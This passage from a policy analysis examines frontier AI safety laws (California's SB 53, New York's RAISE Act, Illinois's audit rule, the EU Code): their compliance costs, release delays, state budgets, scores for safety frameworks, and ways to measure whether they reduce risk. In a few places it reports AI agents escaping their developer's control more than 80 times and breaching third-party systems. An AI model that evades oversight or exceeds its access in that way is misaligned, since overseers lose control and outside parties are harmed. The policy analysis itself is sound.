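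Rinehart concluded that official projections may be too optimistic. For the federal rule, though, two of the three chatbots came within about 16 percent of the official figure, and only Claude's answer was far above it. His case is stronger for California's privacy risk assessments, where Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours in the first year, compared with the official estimate of 120. But he had no records of the hours companies actually worked, so he couldn't tell whether the officials or the chatbots were closer. He calls all the estimates "heroic" and offers the chatbots' answers as a "gut check".

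Official estimates aren't a reliable standard either. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the US Government Accountability Office, which found one federal paperwork estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Three trade groups also told the government that its estimate of 5,000 hours for the AI reporting rule was far too low.

In his article on the RAISE Act, Rinehart treats the chatbots' disagreement as a sign that the law's costs are unpredictable. It could equally mean that chatbots are bad at estimating such costs. A better test would be to ask them about a rule that companies have followed for years, and compare their answers with the companies' timesheets.

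The main conclusion doesn't depend on an exact figure. At an assumed $150 an hour, 2,810 hours cost $421,500, which is 0.08 percent of the $500 million in revenue at which the full duties begin. California's economists used a blended wage of $56.40 an hour for the privacy assessments, which would lower the cost to about $158,000. At $1,000 an hour, a rate for an expensive expert, the cost would be $2.8 million, or 0.56 percent of that revenue.

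### What Alder might spend in a year

Staff hours leave out computing, payments to outsiders and lost sales. The table adds these costs for Alder-2, assuming that Alder has promised serious testing in its framework and that Illinois's audit rule applies. The paperwork hours are the top of Rinehart's range. The token budget is the one AISI used for its simulated network, and 640 volunteers is roughly the number needed to detect a doubling of novices' success in the laboratory. The auditor's rate is the low end of the $500 to $1,000 an hour that California's Department of Justice expects to pay computer science experts in another field, according to the California State Assembly's *Hearing Agenda* (2026). The other figures are invented.

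| Item | Assumption | Total cost | Added cost if Alder already tests and protects its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | 2,810 hours at $150 | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| Simulated network attacks | 100 attempts, each using 100 million tokens at $10 per million | $0.1 million | None |
| Biology trial | 640 volunteers at $5,000 each | $3.2 million | None |
| Safeguards | 10 engineers at $400,000 | $4 million | None |
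| Audit | 2,000 hours at $500 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Launch delay | Two months at $25 million in lost profit a month | $50 million | None, if Alder would have waited anyway |
| All items | | $58.7 million | $1.4 million |

The delay makes up 85 percent of the total. Even two weeks' delay would cost about $12 million, more than all the other items together. Some customers would buy later, which would reduce the loss, but Alder might never recover the money from a large contract lost to a competitor. Among the other items, safeguards and the biology trial cost far more than the paperwork.

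The total is about 2.9 percent of Alder's $2 billion revenue, and the added cost is 0.07 percent. The first figure is about 40 times the second, although the law and the company are the same. An estimate is therefore close to useless unless it states what the company would have done without the law.

Alder also controls much of the cost. Under the three state laws, it could write a minimal framework that doesn't commit it to a biology trial or a delay, and pay for little except the paperwork and, from 2028, the Illinois audit. It has less choice under the EU Code.

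A second or third state law adds much less compliance work than the first. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* even calls the frameworks and transparency reports required by New York and California identical. New York requires more detail, but one document can serve both states. Multiplying Rinehart's hours by the number of states would therefore count the same document several times.

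### Do these laws delay releases?

Delay can cost more than everything else. The best evidence on it comes from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026. The paper covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares their release dates in the EU and the UK with those in the United States. 11 percent of the releases came late to the EU or never came, compared with 7 percent for the UK.

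There were 68 delays and non-releases. This total seems to count a model twice if it was held back in both places, since 11 percent of 375 is about 41 and 7 percent is about 26. Using public sources, GovAI tentatively identified regulation as the main cause of 56 of the 68, or 82 percent. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

When regulation delayed AI launches in Europe, the cause was mostly privacy law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face greater barriers than those that handle text. Companies often blame the AI Act for late launches, as Markeviciute (2026) notes in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, but GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any.

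That result doesn't show that the AI Act won't delay releases. The Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study period, and the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026, after the study ended. The headline of Figueiredo (2026), *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, fairly describes the past but isn't a forecast. The study also relies on companies' public explanations, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator when its product wasn't ready.

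Another limit, which matters more for anyone drafting a law like SB 53, is that GovAI measured delays relative to the American release. If a safety duty makes Alder postpone Alder-2 by two months everywhere, the model still arrives in all three places on the same day, and the study would show no delay. The method can detect delays from rules that hold a model back from one market, as privacy law did, but it would miss most of the delay from a duty that applies in the developer's home market.

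Most of the delays in the study didn't keep Europeans from the best model available. The UK never had to wait for the model ranked highest at the time. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it held that rank, but software developers there could use it from the first day. Meta held back a larger share of its releases than the other companies did, about 26 percent in the EU. Delays generally became rarer over time, and no publicly released model was delayed in the first five months of 2026. Later, American export controls cut off access to Mythos and Fable, and GovAI suggests that such national security rules may now be the greater barrier.

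The EU had more delays than the UK, although the two have broadly similar privacy laws. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and were slower to explain how they applied to language models. An office that runs a frontier AI law could avoid some of these delays by publishing guidance before the duties begin and answering developers' written questions within, say, ten working days.

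A company can also leave a market for good. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on regulation in the UK, warns that companies may do this if the country imposes requirements they don't already meet, which would add to their costs.

### What the state pays

A cost estimate can become wrong when a bill changes in its last weeks, as happened in California. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), written that August, covered a version that would have given the Attorney General incident reports and, from 2030, summaries of yearly audits. The Department of Justice expected to need eight staff, at a cost of about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that.

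Legislators then removed the audits and assigned the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses repeated the old cost figures for the amended text, which included nothing for the emergency office. That cost appeared only in the following year's budget, when the emergency office asked for two staff and $618,000 a year. According to the California State Senate's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), the administration blamed the omission on the late amendments. The Department of Justice still asked for eight staff, although it had lost some of the work.

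| California's requests for SB 53 | Staff | 2026–27 | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 8 | $2.204 million | $2.137 million |
| Office of Emergency Services | 2 | $618,000 | $618,000 |
| Total | 10 | $2.822 million | $2.755 million |

The California State Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* marked both requests "Approve as Budgeted". The table leaves out court time, which costs about $1,000 an hour, and an estimated $2.5 million for planning a public computing cluster, which SB 53 also ordered but is unrelated to checking developers.

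The Department of Justice's request includes $250,000 for outside technical consultants. At $500 to $1,000 an hour, that buys 250 to 500 hours, or at most about a quarter of one expert's working year. It might be enough to review a few frameworks, but it would cover only a small part of the work in a lawsuit over thousands of pages of model logs.

A full regulator would cost much more. In January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature on budgets, estimated that a proposed commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. At $20 million, it would cost about seven times as much as the work under SB 53. Fees, assessments and penalties would generally cover the commission's costs.

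New York will charge large frontier developers for the cost of running its law once the law takes effect in January 2027. If New York's office cost as much as California's work, and two companies split the bill equally, each would pay about $1.4 million a year, more than three times the $421,500 for paperwork. With ten companies, each would pay about $280,000. A state that plans to charge fees should therefore estimate how many companies will pay them before deciding how large an office to set up.

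### Do the laws protect the largest companies?

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue, and Rinehart warns that AI rules could disproportionately hurt smaller innovators. The $421,500 for paperwork would be 8.4 percent of revenue for a company with $5 million in sales and 0.002 percent for one with $20 billion. If the law applied to both, the larger company might welcome it as a barrier to competitors.

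The revenue threshold removes most of this problem in California, New York and Illinois. SB 53 still requires a small company that trains a model above the compute threshold to publish a short report and report incidents, so the bill's supporters were slightly wrong to claim that it would put "no burden on smaller companies". But a company that can pay for such a training run can afford a short report.

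A company whose revenue grows past $500 million takes on the full duties the next year. Based on the figures in Alder's table, these duties would cost a company starting from nothing $8.7 million, or 1.7 percent of its revenue, not counting any delay. A company that already tested its models would pay 0.3 percent. Few companies would turn away customers to avoid either cost, although the higher one could hurt a company that was already losing money.

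The exemption can even favour the newcomer. Birch, the start-up with a powerful model and no revenue, can launch as soon as its model is ready, while Alder waits for the safeguards its framework requires. Birch would not have this advantage in the EU, where the compute threshold applies regardless of revenue. Entrenchment is also a more serious concern there, because the rule would require Birch to pay for evaluations before it had sold anything.

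The requirements can still affect small companies in some ways despite the exemption. A software firm that builds its product on Alder-2 has to wait if Alder delays the launch. If the large developers hire most of the qualified evaluators, a small company that chooses to have its model tested will pay more. Investors may also hesitate to fund a start-up that expects to cross the threshold, although the costs in the table are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

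Neither Rinehart's estimates nor California's fiscal analyses measure any of these effects on competition. The fiscal analyses cover only the government's costs, and GovAI counted late releases without estimating what users lost by waiting. It will also be hard to learn much from the number of companies at the frontier, because if only two or three are above the threshold, one arrival or departure is a large change and could have many causes besides the law.

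A state could collect better figures on compliance costs fairly cheaply. After the first year, it could ask each large developer, in confidence, for the hours its staff spent on each duty, its payments to outside testers and auditors, and the length and cause of any launch delay. It should also ask what the company was already doing before the law. A company that opposes the law has a reason to exaggerate how much the law changed, so the state should ask for budgets and test plans dated before the bill passed.

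## Judging whether it reduces risk

If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, a law that costs Alder $1.4 million a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 70,000. No study could detect a change that small, but an evaluator can still check the steps needed to produce it. The law must change what companies write, the documents must change what companies do, and the new conduct must reduce harm.

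Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the law leads Alder to promise a biology trial it would otherwise have skipped, a 50 percent chance that the promise leads to a better filter, and a 10 percent chance that the filter stops an attack that would have succeeded. The chance that the law prevents an attack this way is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 3 percent. Most of the evidence so far is about the first step, but even if a study showed that the first figure was 90 percent, the total would rise only to 4.5 percent.

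### What the frameworks promise

The most detailed study of the frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. The study, released in December 2025 and later revised, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0 percent on a criterion that its framework didn't mention and 100 percent for an exemplary commitment. "We may consider" scored lower than "we will". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

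The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings. The last column of the table shows what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment any of the twelve made on each criterion.

| | Median | Highest score | Best of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
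| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, at 8 percent. The most common gap was in looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet, where no company scored above 10 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, because companies used words like "severe" without giving a measurable condition. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use.

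The low governance scores are harder to excuse, because a company can appoint a senior risk officer or involve its internal auditors without a scientific advance. Yet the median score for having a risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

A high score means only that a company has written something down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company can earn credit for a capability threshold that is far too high, or for a promise it doesn't keep. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing the model and its tests), although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. A company with careful staff but a short framework would score too low.

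Raters also disagree. This study gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch also counted research and other evidence from outside the frameworks. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

The study provides a baseline for SB 53 but doesn't test the law, because Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's voluntary policy and left out the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53. They kept their criteria fixed so that others could track changes. Somebody should now apply those criteria to the documents companies wrote for California. If those documents scored lower than the voluntary ones, that would support the worry that liability makes companies promise less.

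The study also counted six companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but never published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. METR's count of eight also includes IBM and Samsung.

### Grades from before and after SB 53

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), reviewers grade companies on more than documents, using 37 indicators that include risk assessment, current harms, governance and information sharing. One edition came out in early December 2025, less than a month before SB 53 took effect, and the next came out in July 2026.

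| | December 2025 | July 2026 | Safety frameworks alone, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

One company's grade rose, four fell and three stayed the same. An opponent of SB 53 could conclude that the law failed. A supporter could reply that it protected the American companies from a general decline, because the five American companies fell by an average of 0.4 steps on the grading scale while the three Chinese ones fell by a full step.

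Neither argument is sound. Without xAI, the American average would not have fallen. The institute has also changed the test, which had 33 indicators in an earlier edition. The grades don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out.

Mistral, the EU's leading AI company, came last, and the Future of Life Institute remarks on the contrast between its score and the EU's strict rules. The Commission couldn't yet enforce those rules in July, so Mistral's score is weak evidence that European law does little. The July 2027 edition will be a fairer test of the law.

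### Changes in what companies do

Some things did change in 2026 in ways that a law could explain. The table sets the legal explanation beside the obvious rivals.

| What happened | How a law might explain it | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI wrote new frameworks | Both companies said they wrote them to comply | Very little |
| OpenAI took first place in the index for risk assessment, with a broad set of tests and varied outside testers | SB 53 makes it summarise its tests, and the EU Code requires outside evaluation | More capable models need more testing |
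| Anthropic and OpenAI restricted or shelved models | Breaking a framework became illegal | Federal pressure, and fear of another incident |
| Several companies weakened promises to pause | A legal duty to comply makes a promise riskier | Competition, which Anthropic gave as its reason |

The new frameworks are the clearest effect, and they don't just repeat old text. Anthropic's compliance framework still covers cyberattacks and nuclear threats, which its voluntary policy has dropped. This is good evidence for the first step. It is also suggestive evidence for the second, because staff have to do some work on a risk to keep a plan for it.

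Better evidence would be a disclosure that a company made only because SB 53 required it. The summaries of risk from internal use are the most likely place to find one, but they are confidential, and California has published no incident data. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but public accounts don't establish whether SB 53 or the Attorney General's investigation prompted that disclosure. OpenAI also disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, though SB 53 probably didn't require a report. So the law can't clearly be credited with the most important things the public learned about frontier AI in 2026.

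However, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that reviewers for the index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The retreat began before SB 53, though. xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework, then removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber ability.

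Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says the retreat by the three leading developers happened in the past two years and argues that "no external standard stood in the way". It says no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. That is right about the American state laws but too sweeping for Europe, where a company that has signed the EU Code must find a model's risks acceptable before releasing it.

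The breach of Hugging Face and the access to Australia's Medicare portal both happened while SB 53 was in force, so the law didn't make OpenAI's testing secure. These incidents don't establish whether the testing would have been even less secure without it.

The federal government also intervened repeatedly in 2026, which makes it hard to attribute any change in company behavior to a state law. An executive order in June led to a scheme that gives the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) adds that export controls shut down Anthropic's newest models for 19 days and that OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. A company that became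 more cautious that summer may have been responding more to the Commerce Department than to the risk of a $1 million fine in California.

### Two favourable verdicts

Two think tanks published assessments of the state laws in the autumn of 2026, and both broadly approved. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Bailey also thinks it holds developers to their safety commitments. His support is notable because the institute also published Rinehart's warnings about the cost of New York's bill.

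In a report the Carnegie Endowment published on 10 November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step" and say it shouldn't be the last. They want California to make sure it hears about enough serious incidents and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities grow much faster.

Three contributors have since changed jobs. Michael Chen now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, is at OpenAI. The report states that all three finished their work on it before moving. Its recommendations don't look like favours to a future employer, because they would give the companies more to do. A bigger reason for caution is that Cuéllar and Singer are partly judging their own idea, since they also worked on the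 2025 report whose "trust but verify" approach SB 53 follows.

Both verdicts are that disclosure is a sensible policy while so much is uncertain, not that the laws have reduced risk. Agreement between people with different politics makes that judgment more credible. Carnegie's version also provides a standard that an evaluator can apply fairly soon. If the purpose of SB 53 is to produce evidence for later policy, California should be able to list what its officials have learned only because of the law. It could publish the list, without companies' names, in the first annual report on incidents, due on 1 January 2027.

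### Why nobody can measure the effect on harm

Catastrophes are so rare that even a long period without one is very little evidence that a law works. Suppose frontier AI has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a law cuts this to 1 percent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.98¹⁰, or 82 percent, if the law does nothing, and 0.99¹⁰, or 90 percent, if it works. Someone who was 50 percent confident at the start that the law works should be only about 53 percent confident after ten years without a catastrophe. It would take almost 300 such years for the evidence to favour the law by 20 to 1.

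A catastrophe in the law's first year wouldn't settle the matter either, since it would favour the view that the law does nothing by only 2 to 1.

Researchers often handle a problem like this by comparing many similar places, some with a law and some without. Here there may be two or three companies over the compute threshold, and each sells the same model everywhere. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. Utah rejected the template and California adopted it, but people in both states use the same Alder-2 with the same filters. If California's law makes Alder-2 safer, people in Utah benefit too, and a comparison of the two states would show no effect.

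Chinese developers are also a poor comparison group. They differ from American developers in chip access, government and how often they release model weights. The state laws can also apply to them, at least on paper.

Smaller incidents are common enough to count. If a company loses control of its agents 80 times one year and 40 times the next, the drop is unlikely to be chance, unless a single badly designed test caused dozens of the cases. But the count also depends on how hard the company looks. Suppose Alder has 20 incidents in 2027 and its monitoring catches a quarter of them. In 2028 it has 12 incidents and catches three-quarters. Its reports rise from 5 to 9 even though incidents fell by 40 percent.

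An evaluator can correct for this by estimating the detection rate. Each year an outside tester could stage 20 harmless incidents on Alder's systems without warning the monitoring team. If the team caught 15, the detection rate would be about 75 percent, and 9 reported incidents would imply about 12 real ones. With only 20 staged incidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51 to 91 percent, but the estimate would still be much more informative than the raw count.

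### A comparison that could teach something

The state laws take effect at different times, and this allows some comparisons within a company. The best opportunity is Illinois's audit, which begins in January 2028. It covers the framework but doesn't expressly cover incident reports or updates to employees who have raised concerns. If audits improve conduct, the audited work should improve by more than the unaudited work. Alder's records might show this:

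| Share of deadlines missed | 2027 | 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests promised in the framework (audited from 2028) | 20% | 8% | −12 points |
| Incident reports and updates to employees (not audited) | 20% | 15% | −5 points |

The second row estimates how much Alder would have improved anyway. Subtracting it leaves 7 points as the estimated effect of the audit. Researchers call this method *difference-in-differences*.

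Several things could distort the estimate. Alder has known since 2026 that the audit was coming and may fix problems before 2028, which would make the effect look too small. An audit might also make the whole company more careful, including with its unaudited work. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* explains that the companies that made voluntary commitments at the White House agreed to hire outside auditors of their choice. If those auditors start in 2027, Illinois's rule will add less, and a small measured effect in 2028 wouldn't mean that audits don't work.

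A state with the right to see Alder's records could run a randomized experiment. Suppose Alder has promised 200 routine tests for the year. Officials pick 100 at random, tell Alder in advance that they will inspect those, and then check all 200 when the year ends. If Alder ran 5 of the announced tests late and 20 of the others, a gap that large would occur by chance well under 1 percent of the time, provided the delays were independent. The officials should exclude any test that a launch depends on, because nobody should neglect one of those for the sake of research. The experiment would work properly only once, since Alder would then know that officials check every test.

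These designs test the second step of the chain, whether the documents change what companies do. They require preparation that no state has announced. An article in Lawfare argues that state laws often aren't experiments in any useful sense, because an experiment needs a clear problem, a testable hypothesis, data and an analysis of the results. It praises SB 53's yearly review of definitions, but that review doesn't measure what companies do. Illinois could write down its hypothesis now and ask developers to keep their 2027 records, because it can't reconstruct a baseline after the audits begin.

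### What planning laws did in other industries

Older planning laws provide indirect evidence, and the best of it concerns toxic chemicals. During the 1980s and 1990s, some American states passed laws like the one in Massachusetts, which made factories plan how to use or release less of these chemicals. States without such laws provided a comparison group. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used plants' annual reports of their releases to the federal Toxics Release Inventory to see whether plants covered by these laws did better.

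Bennear found that the covered plants reduced their total releases by more than other plants and were more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. The difference in releases was about 30 percent and lasted for about six years after a law took effect. That is a large effect for rules that mostly left the choice of precautions to the plants.

The plants may have reported lower releases without actually releasing less. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another paper on pollution-prevention plans, explains that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify what plants tell them. Bennear's finding about changed processes makes pure misreporting less likely, although the plants reported those changes themselves too.

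The record on food is more mixed. Before the 1996 rule that required meat and poultry plants to plan for contamination, the US Department of Agriculture found salmonella on about 20 percent of the chickens it tested. The figure was about 11 percent in 1998, when the rule took effect at the largest plants, but had risen to about 16 percent by 2005. These figures are weaker evidence than Bennear's because the rule applied in every state and the department didn't design its sampling to measure national trends. The rule also set limits on salmonella, so nobody can credit the initial fall to planning alone.

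Chemical accidents are closer to AI catastrophes because they are rare and severe. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes how a section of the Clean Air Act and the chemical industry's own programme, Responsible Care, make companies plan for them. Responsible Care required its members to assess their accident risks, write an emergency plan, train employees and inform their neighbours. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than chemical companies outside the programme, which had no real penalties at the time. They studied pollution, not accidents, but their result is a warning about relying on an industry's voluntary plans.

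Whether any of this applies to frontier AI depends on how similar the cases are:

| | Toxic-chemical planning | Frontier AI laws | Effect to expect for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own interest | Wasting less of a chemical saves money | Safeguards can delay a profitable launch | Smaller |
| Duty to carry out the plan | None in Massachusetts | A large developer must follow its framework | Larger |
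| Known remedies | Plants could copy established methods | Experts disagree about what works | Smaller |
| Measuring results | Every plant reports in pounds | Each company chooses its own tests | Smaller |
| Public attention | Spread over thousands of plants | Concentrated on a few famous companies | Larger, if reputation matters to them |

The difference in the company's own interest matters most. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, many of the chemical plants were probably in the second case, where a company wouldn't bother to look for improvements but likes the ones it finds. Alder is more often in the fourth, where the plan tells it to do something that loses money. A 30 percent effect among companies that gained from their plans is weak evidence of a similar effect among companies that would lose from theirs, unless the penalty for ignoring the plan is large, and California's penalty isn't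 large.

The duty to follow the framework partly makes up for this. It might also work better than the size of the fine suggests, because the few companies involved depend on the trust of large customers and of the researchers they want to hire. Nobody has measured how strong this incentive is.

Planning laws have worked when outsiders could compare the results in the same units. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory. A legislature could begin to create one by requiring every large developer to report a few standard figures each year, such as the share of promised tests it finished before launch, the detection rate of its monitoring, and the number of times its agents got past a third party's security.

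If the effect of AI safety plans fades as the effect on toxic releases did, it will probably be for a different reason. A factory that has made the cheap improvements has fewer left to find, whereas each new AI model brings new dangers to plan for, so an AI company is less likely to run out of useful things to do. More likely, writing the plan will become a routine, with staff copying it from one launch to the next. An evaluation after two years would miss that, so a legislature should pay for a second one after about six years.
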